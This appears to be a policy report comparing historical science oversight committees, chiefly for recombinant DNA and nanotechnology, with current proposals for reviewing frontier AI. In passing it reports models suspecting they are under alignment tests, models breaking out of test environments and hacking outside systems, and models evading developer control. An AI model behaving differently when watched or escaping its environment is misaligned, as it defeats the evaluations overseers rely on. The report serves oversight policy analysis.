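| UK AI Security Institute | A company agrees to a test | Government staff | No legal penalty | British ministers |
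| EU scientific panel | The panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines | EU lawmakers |
| UN scientific panel | None: it reports every year on AI in general | 40 experts | Nothing | The UN General Assembly |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, puts its appropriation at $15 million. The FAQ describes a draft bill that would raise this to $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government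 scale. The bill would also establish CAISI in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a similarly named centre within NIST. Until Congress passes such a law, the Commerce Secretary can probably reorganise CAISI about as easily as he renamed it.

CAISI's tests are formally voluntary, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the reviews in a June executive order are too. But companies may have less choice than this suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies are presumably cooperating to stay on good terms with the government, since no licensing law compels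 them to.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the science and technology department. It cannot demand access to a model or delay its release, but companies give it models before the public can use them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute describes testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use when the model suspects it is being tested.

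The EU's scientific panel has more legal weight, although it only advises. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. The alert must include the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents, test the model, order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

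The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They do not examine individual models before release, and no government or company has to act on their findings.

### The advisory committee of 2020

The United States also has an older AI committee, the National AI Advisory Committee. Congress provided for this outside panel in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, along with a committee of federal agencies and a coordinating office in the White House, reusing the structure of the nanotechnology programme. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the panel's members, who advise the President and the coordinating office.

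The committee first met in May 2022. It prepared recommendations for the incoming Trump administration in January 2025 and seems to have done little in public since. The main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would have new expert panels advise the government on which auditors to license, and would not revive the committee.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, roughly the same access as its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

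OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They can presumably refuse a delay, but an evaluator that wants OpenAI to renew its access may find it hard to do so.

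In both cases the company chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. In September, Senator Schiff, a California Democrat, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and he wanted a law requiring every such company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

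### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a self-regulatory framework.

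The accord gave no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

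These commitments remain voluntary, and nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the deadline and still have no audit a year later.

### Bills before Congress

Five recent proposals would put outside review of frontier AI into law. All of them would give the Department of Commerce a central role.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Can the government stop a release? | Effect on state AI safety laws |
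|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private organisations hired by the companies | Only in an emergency | Overrides them |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Private evaluators assigned by the government | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger ones |
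| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Licensed private organisations | Yes, every release needs approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Registered private evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Only for certain imminent risks | Overrides some |

Only the MONITOR Act among these bills would give the government full approval authority over every frontier model, and none of them is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

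### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support one. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan.

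The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government |
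| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The independent verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The bill requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Under this standard, a very useful model could pass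 with a level of risk that would fail a less useful one.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verification organisations. An applicant would have to set out its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A licensed organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out.

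Suppose a very large developer and the Under Secretary both receive a report on 1 March that criticises the developer's protection against model theft. By 15 March the developer must tell the verification organisation what it will do about the problem. The organisation then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must publish the report and send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

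The company may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security or privacy, but it must describe and justify what it removes. Federal officials can see the full text, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad. These reports would come at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the organisation would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

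A company that refused access or failed to respond to a report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The July bill did not directly penalise a company for rejecting the organisation's advice, but it required the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action would be compulsory.

If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could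 then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

### Arguments over the July bill

The sponsors mainly argue that one national standard is better than differing state rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, praises it for not treating every developer alike.

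The main objection was that the bill would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this a bold bet, because the federal replacement might not survive review. According to the official summary, the bill would override state law only on the subjects it covers, such as audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI.

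The same post criticized the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill would let anyone report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but an employee who did so could still lose their job.

Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing system and the criteria for a substantial change to a model. The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

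Assessors may also not yet be able to do the assessments well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar plan from OpenAI on these grounds, saying that its evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by requiring each verification organisation to propose its own methods and keep them up to date. An organisation whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough licensed organisations and how independent they were.

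The bill would also protect these organisations from most lawsuits. Someone injured in a disaster could sue one only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection would probably attract more firms to the work, but a firm that made a careless assessment would risk little more than losing its licence.

### Trahan's revision

In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act. It would create an Office of AI Security within the Department of Commerce, which partly addresses the complaint about the one-line post. The government would assign evaluators to companies, so companies could no longer choose their own. The office could also order a company to correct a problem.

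The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on, although Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues also criticise the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills under consideration, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The argument for this approach is that evaluators can update their methods faster than a government can rewrite a standard, which was also the reasoning behind much of the July text.

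### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy emphasises clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

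The sponsors published a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

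The draft would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep limits on how quickly its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it uses to build them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction.

They consider SAFE the strongest of the bills, but their main objection is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its rules would begin in September 2028. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, which partly answers the objection. The text may also change, since Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts and safety leaders for advice.

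Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would examine each advanced model, and the company would need approval before releasing it. Schiff argues that Congress should act now because it let social media companies regulate themselves and failed to prevent the harm. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, from 2025, would have set up a government testing programme and then used the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements.

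### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

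The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July FRONTIER Act used the same two thresholds but covered more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

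Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Before Hashim's article appeared, Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained sensible policies the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. That statement does not address Hashim's point about the government's power to stop a model.

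### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, wants a permanent AI agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) suggests five members and a chair, because a group would deliberate more and bring in more perspectives than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and penalties, and probably its emergency orders.

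Sunstein leaves two large questions open. He is unsure whether the commission should license AI companies, and whether the companies should pay for it.

Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure on it. The main obstacle is that the Supreme Court has recently rejected most limits on the President's power to dismiss the heads of agencies, so Sunstein thinks Congress probably cannot make the commission independent. He suggests that the President instead publicly promise to remove members only for good cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still matter.

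### A self-regulatory body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by a federal regulator. Companies would submit each model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

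In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They think the model could be reasonable but worry about its funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and a testing body funded by AI companies could have the same conflict of interest. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues note that this does not fully solve the problem, because public members can have conflicts of interest too.

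They would instead have funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards that define a safe model, and have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and software.

A review body for frontier AI would face problems besides funding. Companies now decide which evaluators see a model, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, so a body without guaranteed access could test only what companies chose to show it. But guaranteed access to every leading company's unreleased models would make it a major target for spies. Its test results could also be sensitive, since a report on how well a model helps with a cyberattack could be useful to an attacker. Any certificate it issued could quickly go out of date, because companies keep changing their models after testing.

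## Why some committees changed research practice and others did not

The standing review bodies that clearly changed how scientists worked all dealt with recombinant DNA. The RAC has two rows in the table because its task and powers changed so much.

| Body | Trigger | Legal force | Membership | Openness | Strongest evidence of influence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC, laboratory research | Type of experiment | Funding condition | Scientists, with many lay members from late 1978 | Public meetings, closed for trade secrets | Researchers repeated or relocated insulin experiments to meet its rules | Exempted most experiments by 1981 |
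| RAC, gene therapy | A trial of human gene transfer | Funding condition, with approval authority until 1997 | Scientists, physicians, ethicists and lay members | Public meetings and minutes | Senior NIH scientists could not start a trial until they had supplied safety data | Lost trial reviews in 2019; successor last met in 2025 |
| Institutional biosafety committees | Type of experiment | Funding condition | At least five people, two of them outsiders | Minutes on request, online since 2025 | Rejected or changed some proposals for environmental release | Still operating |
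| GMAG | Any genetic manipulation | Notification compulsory from 1978, advice not binding | Scientists, unions, employers and public-interest members | Mostly private | Laboratories sent in 102 proposals before the law required it | A committee under the safety regulator replaced it in 1984 |
| US nanotechnology advisory panel | A periodic assessment of the whole programme | Advice | Mostly senior people from companies and universities | Published assessments | No known change to an experiment | Still required by law; last assessment in 2023 |
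| US working group on nanotechnology safety (NEHI) | None; agencies set priorities | None over the agencies | Federal officials | Published strategies | Safety spending rose from 2006 to 2010, though the cause is unclear | Still operating |
| OECD working party | A missing or unsuitable test method | None over companies | Government delegations | Published drafts and guidelines | Regulators use its test methods | Still operating |

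The two fields differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause, so cases within a single field are more useful. The EPA, for example, has imposed conditions on makers of carbon nanotubes but has mostly just asked makers of nanoscale titanium dioxide for information, because only the nanotubes count as a new chemical. The agency faced similar uncertainty about both materials, so the newness or variety of the science does not fully explain why oversight of nanotechnology was weak.

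### What made researchers comply

Scientists had an obvious reason to follow the NIH Guidelines, because they could lose their grants if they didn't. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, lists this first among the reasons the system worked. The best example is Martin Cline, who lost some of his grants after treating patients without permission. But in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (2020), Hammond, who has long campaigned for stricter rules, points out that the NIH has never cut off an institution's funding for recombinant DNA research, even when its local committee had not met for years. Cline's case does not contradict this. Refusing one scientist's grant has few consequences for the NIH, whereas cutting off a university would stop the work of many people who had done nothing wrong. This may be why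 some universities neglected their committees while individual researchers still worried about their grants.

Funding without rules attached also did little to change research practice. Federal agencies paid for much nanotechnology research, but neither the advisory panel nor NEHI had binding safety conditions for researchers.

Review before the work began changed practice when people waited for it, but it could not account for what was learned later. The NIH team that wanted to put marked cells into cancer patients had to produce its safety data first, and nanotube makers had to accept the EPA's conditions. But Gary Strobel injected his elm trees three days after applying for permission, without waiting for a decision. The RAC reviewed the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger almost four years before his death, so it could not have known about the liver reactions in volunteers treated before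 him.

Clear categories of risk helped people who already meant to comply. In 1976 a biologist could look up mouse DNA and find the containment she needed, while nearly half the nanomaterials researchers in the Zaragoza survey said their institutions had no rules. But laboratories also sent their plans to GMAG, which started with only a few examples and decided each case separately. The EPA's 2017 reporting rule for nanomaterials was precise but drew few reports, partly because of its broad exemptions.

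The evidence for having a committee in every institution is mixed. Some local committees rejected or changed proposals, but others barely met. The national rules were also already affecting experiments in 1976, when local committees mainly certified laboratories. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes similar problems in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which set up a city committee in 1977 to oversee the committees at Harvard and MIT. By the spring of 1979, the city committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The city had also accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in 1978, and the mistake went unnoticed until the biotechnology company Biogen asked about them in 1980.

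Cambridge's rules affected research while they were in force. They banned P4 laboratories, and David Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that he could not do research that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away until Harvard finished building its own P3 laboratory. Scheffler also says that Walter Gilbert took his gene-cloning work to Porton Down because he feared that the city's rules would delay it, so that trip should not be attributed to the RAC alone.

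Recombinant DNA researchers worried about harsher legislation from the start. At Asilomar, Paul Berg warned that if the scientists' recommendations looked self-serving, "we will run the risk of having standards imposed", according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The threat of legislation helps explain why biotechnology companies voluntarily followed the NIH Guidelines in 1977. Few nanomaterial companies responded to the voluntary schemes of 2006 and 2008, partly because no such law seemed close. But most biotechnology companies were still complying in 1982, four years after the bills in Congress had failed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an article about local biosafety committees, attributes that failure partly to the success of the Guidelines.

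Biogen's choice of site suggests that companies feared unpredictable rules as well as strict ones. The company took no NIH money and could have built its American laboratory almost anywhere. It chose Cambridge partly to be near Harvard and MIT, and partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring towns might still ban the work. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to have the city reconsider its permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but left after residents objected and the city considered a ban, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. In California, by contrast, Genentech and Cetus put their laboratories outside Berkeley because they expected regulation there.

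The members' professional standing mattered most in 1974, when eleven scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments but could not compel them to. Within a month, Roy Curtiss pledged to stop his own. But eminence was not enough for the nanotechnology advisory panel, which included chief executives and leading scientists but has had no visible effect on laboratory work. Respect for a colleague can also weaken oversight. The inspector who visited Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory overlooked the missing airlock because Bedson had a reputation for care.

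Most of these cases fit the explanation that oversight changed practice when someone examined the work before it began and the researcher could lose a grant, a reputation, a court case or the right to sell a product by going ahead anyway. NEHI and the nanotechnology advisory panel did not see researchers' plans and could not threaten them with any of these losses. The 1974 pause is an exception because it changed practice without any review, but it lasted only seven months. With so few cases, luck and personality may also have mattered a good deal. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time as NIH director from 1976 to 1978 on recombinant DNA, and a less interested director might have achieved much less with the same committee.

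### Whether oversight prevented harm

There is fairly good evidence that oversight changed research practice. It is much harder to show that oversight prevented harm, because recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than many people feared.

Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. If none of *n* independent experiments causes harm, one can be 95 percent confident that the average risk per experiment is below about 3/*n*. For a round 100 million experiments, that limit is about 3 in 100 million. But if one experiment in 10,000 belonged to a much more dangerous class, there would have been only 10,000 of those, and the same record would show only that their average risk was below about 3 in 10,000. Both calculations also assume that someone would have noticed any harm.

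The best test of the early precautions is what happened after the NIH removed them. By 1981 it had exempted most experiments, and no documented outbreak followed. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company's president took water samples from the sewers and answered questions from city officials, but no harm from the spill has been documented. The strict rules of 1976 therefore probably prevented very little harm in routine cloning.

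That does not make the rules a mistake. Walters argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most. He is defending a committee he served on, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger later proves small. A fairer complaint is that the rules stayed strict for too long. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was worried by early 1979 that the NIH was loosening them too slowly. Walters blames this partly on the lack of a clear revision procedure in the 1976 Guidelines. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out what the risks were.

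The safety record is less informative about experiments that never became exempt. Hammond cites an analysis of 128 containment breaches involving recombinant DNA that laboratories reported to the NIH between 2004 and 2017. If none of the breaches started an outbreak, that may be because the remaining precautions worked or because the microbes were unlikely to spread anyway. The EPA's conditions on nanomaterials have probably reduced some workers' exposure, but lower exposure is not a measure of how many illnesses were avoided.

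### What the scientists left off the agenda

Two historians of the controversy, Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, criticised the scientists for treating recombinant DNA mainly as a problem of laboratory safety. This framing made biologists the natural experts and left little room for questions about weapons, ethics or commerce.

The clearest example is biological warfare. In his opening remarks at Asilomar, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). One of the conference's working groups had proposed a statement calling for a treaty against making genetically altered microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out. When participants objected in the final session, Berg offered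 a vaguer sentence saying scientists should not do some experiments with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

Wright thinks the omission was political. In an email published in *spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, she argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Berg's own remark about having standards imposed gives this some support.

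Berg replies that a three-day meeting had to focus on the immediate question of whether the planned experiments were dangerous. The participants accepted that others would deal with the remaining issues as they became more pressing and easier to assess. The narrower agenda also made agreement more likely, since biologists who disagreed about military research could still agree on containment measures such as air locks.

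In 1976 Krimsky joined a citizens' board that Cambridge had set up to study the research, alongside clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. Scheffler reports that the board concluded that decisions about risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". But it put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit, so a narrow agenda was not only a way for scientists to protect themselves. The wider membership still made a difference, because the board asked for site inspections and health monitoring that the NIH did not require. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, the board held public meetings twice a week that autumn, and the city council unanimously adopted the resulting ordinance.

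Berg's promise that others would take up the remaining questions in time held up well for gene therapy, where the RAC had a list of ethical questions ready before anyone proposed a trial, but badly for weapons. The Soviet Union had started a secret programme to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met. In 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that the treaty covered such weapons, but this did not stop the Soviet work, and a statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it either. But a discussion in 1975 might have led the NIH to consider deliberate misuse much earlier. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) traces the first federal policies on civilian research that others could misuse to a 2004 report, and the main ones date from 2012 and 2014.

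Scholars still disagree about what Asilomar shows. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) take the first NIH Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Both call the approach self-regulation, but the scientists were also under outside pressure. By the end of 1978, Congress had threatened to legislate, several cities had written their own rules, and a cabinet secretary had put many lay members on the RAC. Nobody knows how well the scientists would have regulated themselves without that pressure.

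Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes over religious belief or strong economic interests. The scientists at the 1975 meeting could compromise because nearly all of them wanted the research to continue, but people who think a practice is wrong have little reason to negotiate its safety rules.

### Why most of the committees lost power

*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, a history of American biotechnology rules, attributes the loosening of the Guidelines to a better understanding of the risks. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, rejects this kind of explanation. She argues that governments, companies and scientists settled the issue by pressing their own interests, and that the technical problems remained unresolved.

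Evidence and competition each partly explain why the RAC loosened its rules. The evidence about *E. coli* K-12 was real, and the RAC mostly exempted the experiments that this evidence covered while continuing to review work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. That is roughly what one would expect if evidence guided the choice. But the first large revision came before the polyoma results appeared in full, and scientists in Britain and the United States kept pointing to easier rules abroad. Competition probably made the loosening faster than the evidence alone would have.

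Success also created work that a national committee was poorly suited to do, such as reviewing many similar gene therapy trials. Meanwhile, industry was funding a growing share of health research, so rules that depended on federal grants gave the NIH less control. According to figures in Walters's foreword, federal spending on health research and development roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's spending tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion.

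Officials often justified closing or weakening a committee by saying that its field had matured. That is a good reason to relax the rules if it means people understand the risks better. If it means only that many more people use the technology, it is a poor reason, because more people may be exposed to whatever risks remain.

Exempting most K-12 experiments in 1981 was sound because scientists had studied the strain and the RAC kept control over the unusual cases. Replacing GMAG was also reasonable, at least for laboratory safety, because the law still required notification and the new committee advised a regulator with inspectors. The NIH had a good case for giving up approval of gene therapy trials once the FDA was reviewing them too. It had a much weaker case in 2019 for ending the public reviews and the updates to the public database of adverse events. The nanotechnology advisory panel's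 2023 argument was weaker still, because it relied largely on how widely people funded and used the technology.

Sometimes the better response is to change what triggers review. In 1987 the National Research Council concluded that recombinant DNA did not make an organism uniquely dangerous, and that reviewers should look at the organism's traits and where people would use it. This was a good reason to drop recombinant DNA as the trigger, but not to ignore dangerous organisms made in other ways. The NIH did not propose basing its laboratory rules on biohazards in general until August 2026.

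Scientists sometimes opposed losing a committee. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the RAC, but when the NIH tried to do so in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology objected. The society had campaigned in 1977 against Senator Kennedy's bill, which would have created a new regulator, but by 1996 it evidently saw some value in an advisory committee that scientists knew.

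More Massachusetts communities regulated recombinant DNA as the industry grew. Scheffler counts ninety in Greater Boston with their own regulations by 2024. Many adopted them to attract biotechnology companies, which wanted to know the rules before paying for a building.

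## Which design features would carry over to a frontier AI review body

The recombinant DNA committees had two advantages that a review body for frontier AI would lack. The NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw the money, and bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. An AI review body could copy some of the committees' design features almost directly but would have to redesign others.

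### How frontier AI differs from the earlier fields

The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a rule attached to research grants would barely affect them. The obvious substitute is a law that applies regardless of who funds the work. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers several such laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Governments could also attach conditions to their contracts for AI services, but a company could avoid those conditions by declining the contract.

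The small number of frontier AI developers would make a review body's caseload easier to manage. If six companies each submitted six models a year, a national body would receive three a month, fewer than half as many submissions as Britain's GMAG handled. But independent reviewers would be harder to find, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for one of these companies, used to, or would like to. The RAC had a similar problem in 1975, but thousands of laboratories later began using recombinant DNA, which gave it many more experts to choose from.

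A model is also much easier to steal than a laboratory, because anyone who copies its file of numbers, called weights, has the whole model. The RAC could require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but nobody has a dependable equivalent for a stolen model. It will run on any sufficiently powerful computers, and whoever has the weights can train away its safeguards.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that governments have controlled physical things, such as uranium, much more successfully than software or knowledge. American export controls on encryption probably slowed its spread, but people determined to get strong encryption still got it. Genetic engineering was easier to govern because it involves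 cell cultures and patients, and strict laws already covered much of that work.

Vermeer also doubts that the 1974 pause is a good precedent for pausing AI. Recombinant DNA researchers were a fairly small community who broadly agreed that the risks were real. He sees no such agreement about AI, and points out that many signatories of a 2023 call for a moratorium ignored it. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but a review body probably needs less agreement. The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous the work was but still voted for a common set of precautions.

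In a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace examined the Asilomar conference as a possible precedent for acting early on AI risks. The comparison works best for near-term dangers, because the biologists were arguing about experiments they could do, and wanted to do, within months.

Vermeer's comparison is less convincing where he treats recombinant DNA as a civilian technology and sets biological weapons aside as a separate subject. The Soviet weapons programme used the same techniques, so the two were never fully separate. An AI review body should consider deliberate misuse from the beginning.

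### Review before a defined step

Prior review worked when researchers could recognise the step that needed permission and could delay it. Putting foreign DNA into a bacterium and treating the first patient were both such steps. An AI company takes at least four steps that might also suit prior review.

| Step | Advantage as a trigger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The amount of computing is easy to define | Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
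| First general use inside the company | Staff do not yet rely on the model | Outsiders cannot see it happen |
| Release to customers | Anyone can check whether it has happened | The company may already have used the model for months |
| Publication of the weights | Easy to recognise | Nobody can reverse it |

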